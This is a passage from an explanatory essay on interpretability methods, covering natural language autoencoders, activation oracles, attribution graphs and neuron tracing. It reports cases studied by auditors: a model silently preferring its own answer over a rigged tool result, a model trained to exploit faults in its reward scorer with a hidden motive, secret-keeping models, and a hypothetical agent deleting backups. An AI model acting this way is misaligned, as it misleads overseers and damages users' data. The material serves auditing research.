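A more decisive test would keep the text the same and change only the activations. Suppose a model knows that the answer to a question is C, and the prompt also contains a hint that the answer is C. An experimenter could suppress the effect of the hint in one run and the model's own knowledge in another. If the model answers C both times, the text is identical but the cause of the answer differs. A model that reads its own mechanism should explain the two answers differently, which it couldn't do from the text alone. Lindsey's experiment with "bread" has this design, although it concerns a planted word and not a decision. Doi and colleagues and Cheah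 and colleagues changed only the text, so their results can't show whether the models used anything besides the text.

Researchers can also look inside the network for the connection between a report and the state it describes. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers need evidence that the report and the state share a causal process. Gurnee and colleagues took a step in this direction by switching off attention heads. For a trained model, the equivalent would be to find parts whose removal degrades the explanation but leaves the decision unchanged.

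A model that had only learned to predict the tools' output should repeat their mistakes, so those mistakes could provide a further test. Li and colleagues' trained model scored slightly higher than its training labels, 45 against 43, on a measure of how well a separate program could use the descriptions to predict where features would be active. This is weak evidence that the model was reading its own processing, because a model that learns from many noisy labels can average out their errors.

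For many purposes, a good prediction would be enough. If a trained agent says that the notes file led it to delete the backups, the owner can check this by having someone rerun the session without the file. Li and colleagues say that such reports always need checking against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. But these models mostly learned to report which inputs mattered, so even a true report is only a summary explanation. They also did much worse on kinds of influence they weren't trained on, and an unexpected deletion could easily have a cause of that kind.

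## Can a second model translate the activations into words?

Li and colleagues could train a model to describe activations only where a tool had already supplied correct answers, and nobody has such answers for most activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train without them. In Anthropic's method, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of a model translates an activation into English and a second copy translates the English back into an activation. If the result is close to the original, the English must have carried information about it. An NLA writes whole sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens can name only single tokens.

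### From activation to text and back

The researchers start with a target model, whose weights stay fixed. They record its residual stream at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale this vector to length one.

The *verbalizer* is a copy of the target model. It receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token's vector, and writes a description in a few short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total. The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

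If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate, training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average of } \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It samples descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more likely.

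Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

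Two untrained copies can't do this, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

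### Why the text doesn't have to be true

The loss compares the reconstructed activation with the original, without evaluating the text in between. If the verbalizer wrote "banana" for every activation about tax law, and the reconstructor learned to turn "banana" into a typical tax-law activation, the pair would score well. Only the warm start and a penalty for drifting from the style learned there keep the text readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

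In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) showed that the score depends little on whether the statements are true. They started training an NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B from entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses. It reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

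Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found something similar without planting it. He trained small NLAs on stories built from templates, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A second reconstructor that had not been trained on the original pair's texts mostly did not rely on it, so the false wording was a private code within that pair.

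Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the wording and layout probably carry little hidden information. But these tests can't rule out a code that survives translation. If "banana" were code for tax law, for example, the French description would say "banane", and a reconstructor that knows French might still decode it as tax law.

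### A rigged calculator and a reply in Russian

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem and had returned to that answer instead of using the tool's. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

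They checked the first part of this account with an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features contributed to later features and to the output. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, before the tool had run. When the model wrote its answer, it drew more strongly on its own number than on the tool's.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. The NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. In one transcript, these references began before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and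 rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

This made the researchers suspect the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess which language an English prompt had originally been written in.

Both readings held up, but it's less clear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the two behaviours to two older Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, without giving them any activations, and asked for five possible causes. For the calculator, both models put the right cause first in all ten attempts. For the language switching, the right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts with Opus 4.1 and in six out of ten with Opus 4.5. An investigator could have thought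 of these explanations without the NLA, although it may have made one of them seem more worth pursuing.

### Editing the text and steering with the difference

An NLA also offers a way to test part of a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, with a first line that ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's residual stream at the line break:

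$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

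This might only show that a vector made from the word "mouse" makes a model say "mouse". A second experiment avoids that problem by using an edit that names no number. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for a random odd number, Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

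In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this links the activation to the choice, but point out that the result would be the same whether the activation held a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

Steering also tests only the words that someone edits. The subtraction largely cancels whatever the two versions share, including anything false. The rabbit description contained the invented line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", and the experiment would have produced much the same result without it.

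### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Such inventions, or *confabulations*, are common. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the descriptions into single claims and compare each one with the text the target model had read. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. These figures overstate the error rate, because a correct statement about something the model had inferred or planned could also count as unsupported.

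One source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern with Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text.

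This seems to have two causes. First, the activation may not contain the details. Simple classifiers that Dingeto trained to read activations in Qwen2.5-7B recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general topic. Second, the verbalizer is a language model, so when details are missing it can make up plausible ones.

The other reason is that a wrong detail barely increases the reconstruction error. Suppose a description with the right theme and the right name gives an error of 0.150. A wrong name might raise it to 0.151, while a wrong theme might raise it to 0.400. Training then strongly discourages wrong themes but barely discourages wrong names. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher.

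More training doesn't reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's NLAs for Claude, and it rose as reconstruction improved in the three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on open models. Lek and colleagues lowered the rate by instead rewarding descriptions for how well they help recover an activation from noisy copies of it. Unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%, and the descriptions stayed about as useful.

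The reconstructor can't reliably show which individual claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one by one and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than removing an unrelated false claim, and both trends were too noisy to judge individual claims. The researchers put more trust in a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, since such claims are more often true.

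All the deleted claims were about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. An investigator needs help with claims about the model's reasoning. Šekrst and Geld give the example of describing an activation as one that "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right vector. If so, the part about softening bad news could be false without worsening the score.

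### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers specific questions about an activation, such as whether the text is in French. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the target model on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about instructions in the system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions about which words came just before or after the activations.

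They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep a secret. One group of models gave hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It hadn't been trained on activations from these models, so it wasn't just repeating memorized answers. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used NLAs to recover most of the secret words by describing how the activations of such models differed from those of the original models.

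An oracle that answers correctly on questions with known answers can still be unreliable on others. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that many answers were too vague to be wrong, and that oracles confidently made things up when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text, as any reader could.

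The question can also lead the oracle to invent an answer. If asked whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker, an oracle could answer yes because the question suggests it. An NLA gets no such cue, so its repeated references to Russian are better evidence that the model did.

Repeating a question helps filter out guesses. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for the secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight attempts agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of cases passed the filter.

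### Contents without the steps between them

A structural explanation has to show how each variable produced the next, but an NLA at best describes what one activation contains at one token and one layer. It can't show which part of the activation led to which claim, or what the model did with the contents afterwards.

What an NLA reveals can also depend on which layer it translates. Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit known faults in the program that scores answers during training. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the network produced text about the scoring program and its faults. One for a layer two-thirds of the way through often produced text about the model's individual biases, but not about the scoring program they were meant to exploit. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without seeing the training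 data, an AI auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the earlier-layer NLA and in under 3% with no NLA.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether such tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one when they renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". They collected over a thousand proposed changes of this kind and asked AI predictors which ones would affect Gemma's behaviour. Every predictor was given the conversation, and some could also use a tool to read Gemma's activations. A predictor's score is the chance that it rates a change that affects Gemma's behaviour above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

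| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| List of active features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 examined changes that mattered.

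Without that link, a description can mislead. Gemma once looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user hadn't named a channel. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known example. In fact Gemma had copied a default value from the instructions for another tool, and changing that value changed the answer.

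This test excluded interventions, because a predictor that could run them could measure the answer directly. It therefore leaves open whether NLAs are useful for suggesting what to intervene on.

The owner of the deleted backups could use one that way, given access to the model's activations. Describing all 10,000 tokens of the session at 500 tokens each would produce five million tokens for a single layer, so it would make sense to start near the delete command. If the descriptions there kept mentioning backups, that would be fairly good evidence that the agent had represented the folder as backups and not as junk, which the event log couldn't show. The owner still wouldn't know whether that representation influenced the deletion. In the calculator case, showing that kind of influence required the attribution graph.

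## How is a decision traced through the network step by step?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic produces an attribution graph for a single prompt. The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku in earlier sections, such as the two paths for adding 36 and 59, came from this method.

Tracing a decision through a transformer is hard because MLP neurons are nonlinear, so each input doesn't necessarily have its own separate effect. In the toy network, removing either T or K takes unit N from 1 to 0, so it isn't obvious how much of N came from T. Circuit tracing gets around this by replacing the MLPs with something more readable and holding the other nonlinear parts fixed.

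### A stand-in for the MLPs

The replacement is a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network that learns to imitate the MLPs. It consists of features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $h'_\ell$ is the stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, the activations $a_\ell$ of the features in that layer and the imitated MLP output $\hat y_\ell$ are

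$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_\ell\, h'_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{\text{dec}}_{k \to \ell}\, a_k$$

JumpReLU keeps a number that is above a threshold and turns any other number into zero. Training reduces the squared distance between $\hat y_\ell$ and the real MLP output at every layer. It also penalises active features, so that nearly all features are zero on any one token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and its reconstruction error is about 22%.

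Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needed only features in layer 1. In the longer graph, however, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then kept reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

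A *replacement model* is the original model with these features in place of its MLPs, and it only roughly approximates the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 50% of cases. This test was harder than one on ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

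For a single prompt, the researchers can build a *local replacement model* that gives exactly the same output as the original. If an MLP's output at some position is 10 and the features supply 8, they add an *error node* that supplies the missing 2. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed at their values from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

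### Contributions, worked for a small graph

With those parts fixed, the contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is a product, and the contributions to a target add up to its total input $u_t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad u_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. To find the weight, the method follows what $s$ writes into the stream along every fixed path to $t$, then takes the dot product with the direction that $t$ reads.

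Suppose a Dallas feature writes the vector (2, 1) for each unit of its activation, and an attention head carries half of that, (1, 0.5), to the last token. If a Texas feature there reads the direction (0.6, 0.4), the weight from Dallas to Texas is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the Dallas feature has an activation of 5, it contributes 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the Texas feature. The table extends this invented example to a small graph.

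| From | To | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Error node | Texas | | | 1 |
| "capital" | Say a capital | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Texas | Score of "Austin" | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Say a capital | Score of "Austin" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dallas | Score of "Austin" | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |

Texas receives 5 in total, and "Austin" gets a score of 6. By these numbers, switching off the Dallas feature would reduce Texas to 1 and "Austin" to 2.6. Someone can test this prediction on the original model.

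Real graphs are far too big to read, with up to millions of connections even for short prompts. To decide what to keep, the method converts contributions into shares. Texas supplies half of the score of "Austin", and Dallas supplies 80% of Texas, so Dallas has an influence of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 through Texas. Its direct connection adds 1/6, for a total of 0.57. The error node has an influence of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If $M$ is the matrix of all the shares, one formula adds up the influence along every path, however long:

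$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The same calculation shows how much of an answer the features account for. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the other 39% came from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the prompt.

Pruning then removes the least influential nodes and connections. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, which typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 connections.

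### Labels and groups

Researchers label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly and at the tokens it promotes. They also group features that play the same role on this prompt into *supernodes*. For example, when the model completes an acronym, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can form one supernode, because only the initial D matters.

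Features with similar labels can play different roles in a decision. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to stand for green and were both active when a model named the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature was connected to later features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question asked for the hex code of green.

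The Anthropic team then had Claude Opus 4.7 rank similar-looking features by how likely each was to affect an answer. Scores ranged from 0 (the right feature came first) to 1 (it came last), and averaged 0.45 with the usual information and 0.36 when Claude could also see the later connections. The connections helped, but the test covered only ten groups of features and the score was still far from zero, so a label isn't trustworthy until it has been tested with an intervention.

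### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the word "capital" promoted a group of features that makes the model output the name of a capital, which in turn promoted a group that makes it output "Austin". The path through Texas led to the same "Austin" group, in parallel with the shortcut from Dallas.

The trace so far describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself by suppressing one group at a time, setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group and left the "Texas" group largely unchanged.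 Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model continue with words that weren't capitals.

To produce "Sacramento", the researchers swapped in features for California, which they found by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". That trace gave a graph of the same shape. Swapping in some places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the circuit less naturally.

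The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other groups. The intervention holds the network at the altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's outputs.

Other researchers have found the intermediate step in other models:

- Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, traced 100 such questions in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They found a group for the middle step in 97. Suppressing it made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely.
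- Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using plain neurons. They picked out 23 of the 257 neurons that contributed most, and these fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Five of the six groups changed the model's answer when the researchers altered them. The exception was the group for "state".

### What the graph leaves out

Because the method takes the attention weights as given, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it had followed "Aunt" before.

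The problem is worse when the choice happens in attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced "B" to a feature at the correct option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further by hand to find three features that seem to mark correct answers. In many cases, they say, the omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". A trace of the agent's delete command could likewise show that something in the notes file contributed to the command without showing why the model attended to it.

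In principle, the same arithmetic can be extended to attention. The query and key behind a head's score are each a sum of contributions from features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. But 235 active features at each token make about 55,000 pairs, and several heads may contribute jointly. Ameisen and colleagues mention earlier attempts to multiply features through the query and key matrices. Some newer tools still don't break down attention scores this way, including the neuron-based method of Arora and colleagues and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an automated system built on that method.

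Graphs also include only active features, although an answer can depend on a feature staying off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the features for being unable to answer were inactive. The researchers found the inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", which works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

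Error nodes sometimes hide the source of a decision. When a user used scrambled letters to ask for malware, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Even the features that a graph includes may interact differently in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of steps are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

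Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate dates from March 2025, covers one model, and depends on the researchers' own judgment of what counts as satisfying. Still, someone who needs a particular decision explained can't choose a prompt for which the method works.

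### Longer outputs

Each graph explains one output token. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build the graph backwards from that token, expanding the most influential nodes first and stopping at a set number. This keeps the graph manageable, but the user must still choose which of several hundred output tokens to trace.

The detector that Shen and colleagues built for chains of thought traces only a few tokens per sentence. It turns the graphs into a score, so no one reads them as explanations, but tracing selected tokens could also make it practical to cover a long text. However, this would miss any decision the model made at an unselected token. For example, someone who traced only the last word of a rhyming line, and didn't follow the connections back, would miss that the model had planned the rhyme at the line break.

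### Features, neurons or pieces of the weights

A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation to train, and it introduces errors that the original model doesn't have. Its features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and larger transcoders had even more specialised features. Much of the grouping into supernodes is done to recombine these narrow features.

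Neurons avoid the reconstruction errors because they are the model's own parts. Researchers had mostly given up on them as too muddled, but Arora and colleagues found small circuits of neurons by making two changes. They measured each neuron's activation instead of the MLP's combined output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating contributions, which replaces the nonlinear parts with linear ones that are accurate for the given prompt.

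The main test was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". About 100 of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to control the choice. Fixing all but about 200 neurons at their average activation preserved almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing only those 200 removed almost all of it. Starting from the 1,000 neurons that contributed most, it took roughly 100,000 connections to reproduce 80% of the preference.

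Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders outperformed neurons on every measure they used. Arora and colleagues object that, in this comparison, Ameisen's team only discarded weakly active neurons and never ran the tracing method on neurons directly. The objection seems fair, though it doesn't show that neurons would have performed better than transcoders.

The work from autumn 2026 bears on whether learned features are needed. If most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, there is much less to untangle. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak activations are counted and what counts as a single job. According to the essay, many neurons that look muddled started with one meaning and gradually added related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The texts that activate this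 neuron would look random to someone who hadn't seen it develop.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow a concept from one layer to the next without a transcoder. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This is encouraging for tracing because a reader could still recognise what a large group of neurons contributes. Tigges and colleagues found that another model could use written descriptions of neurons to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, when the alternative was random text.

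These results remove the main argument for training features before tracing anything, but the graphs are still large. inneratom-ai found that larger models use more neurons per token, so grouping will probably matter more as models grow. Learned tools also still do better at some tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

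*Parameter decomposition* takes a third approach and divides up the weights instead of the activations. It looks for simple pieces that add up to the original weight matrix, such that any one input needs only a few of them. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

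For the input (1, 1), the first piece gives (3, 3) and the second gives (0, 0), so the second could be removed without changing the output. For the input (1, −1), only the second piece matters. The matrix's four separate entries would also add up to the matrix, but both inputs would then need all four. An explanation of a decision would list the pieces needed for it and what each one does.

The approach is attractive because pieces of the weights are parts of the mechanism itself, whereas features are what it produces. It could also cover the part of attention that attribution graphs omit, because queries and keys come from weight matrices too. But the pieces are hard to find, and someone still has to label them and show how they work together. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described the results as initial success in small-scale settings.

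Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team no longer puts most of its effort into breaking whole models down into parts. Its current work includes investigating particular incidents, where the question is often what drove a model's decision.

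### What one traced decision costs

Most of the computing goes into building the transcoder, which is done only once per model. For Google's Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter version and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $630 and $11,500. Leading models are much larger than either. Tracing with neurons instead of a transcoder avoids this expense.

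A full graph is realistic only for short prompts, because the computation it requires grows with the number of active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku averages about 235 active features per token, so a ten-token prompt has about 2,350, and the 10,000-token session with the deleted backups would have about 2.35 million.

Human labour used to be the larger obstacle. Labelling and grouping one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, according to Patel and colleagues. If only a quarter of prompts give a satisfying result, each success takes four to eight hours, assuming that failures take as long.

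Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of features with GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model. It describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then groups the features by these descriptions. This costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph and $0.60 for one with 585 features. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and had to pick which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups of roughly the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This test probably favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini had formed them from the same kind of descriptions. When the model had to recognise texts that activate a group, it was right 82% of the time for both automatic and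 human groups.

For each neuron, ADAG computes a profile of which input tokens drove it and which possible outputs it raised or lowered, then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes labels, and a second tries to predict the profiles from the labels alone. On questions about state capitals, Arora and colleagues found that automatic labels did about as well as human ones at predicting the inputs (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78) and better at predicting the effects on outputs (0.81 and 0.65). A person still has to choose the number of groups.

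Because the labels take little effort to produce, researchers can also search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model rate them, and read the ten most promising, of which two were worth reporting. In one, Gemma-2-2B completed a sentence about a highway that follows "the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text never mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

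The automation is weakest where precision matters. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues' labels were too coarse to capture the structure that earlier work had found. Their system does not use a feature's location in the network or its connections, the information that separated the two features for green. People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be one for sums ending in 5, because of the text that usually followed it. They noticed the error only because they could test the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100, which has no equivalent for a decision to delete a folder because the possible cases cannot be completely listed.

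## How do experiments test an explanation against the mechanism?

When researchers can't list every possible case, they have to pick a few interventions, predict what each should do if the explanation is true, and run them on the model.

Suppose someone explains the deleted backups by saying that the notes file activated a feature for disposable files, and that this feature raised the score of the delete command. At least four predictions follow:

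- Suppressing the feature makes the delete command less likely.
- Changing what the notes say about the folder changes the feature.
- While the feature stays at its original value, changing the notes barely affects the command.
- Changing parts of the network that the explanation leaves out barely affects the command either.

If the notes also influenced the command by a route the explanation missed, the first two predictions could still come true, but the third would fail.

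### A sentence with two names

Researchers have tried many of these tests on one small case. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, predicts the next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names and measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

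GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and the explanation uses 26 of them. Three groups do the main work:

1. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
2. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" is for "subject") carry this signal to the last token, where it steers the next group away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

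Two other groups of heads detect the repetition in a different way. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against mistakes. Backup Name Mover Heads take over when an experimenter removes the Name Mover Heads.

### Comparing outputs

The weakest test, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the explanation predict the same outputs as the model. The rule "choose the name that occurs once" passes on nearly all of these sentences, even though it includes no attention heads.

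As with addition, mistakes are more informative. If GPT-2 relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the mistakes. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

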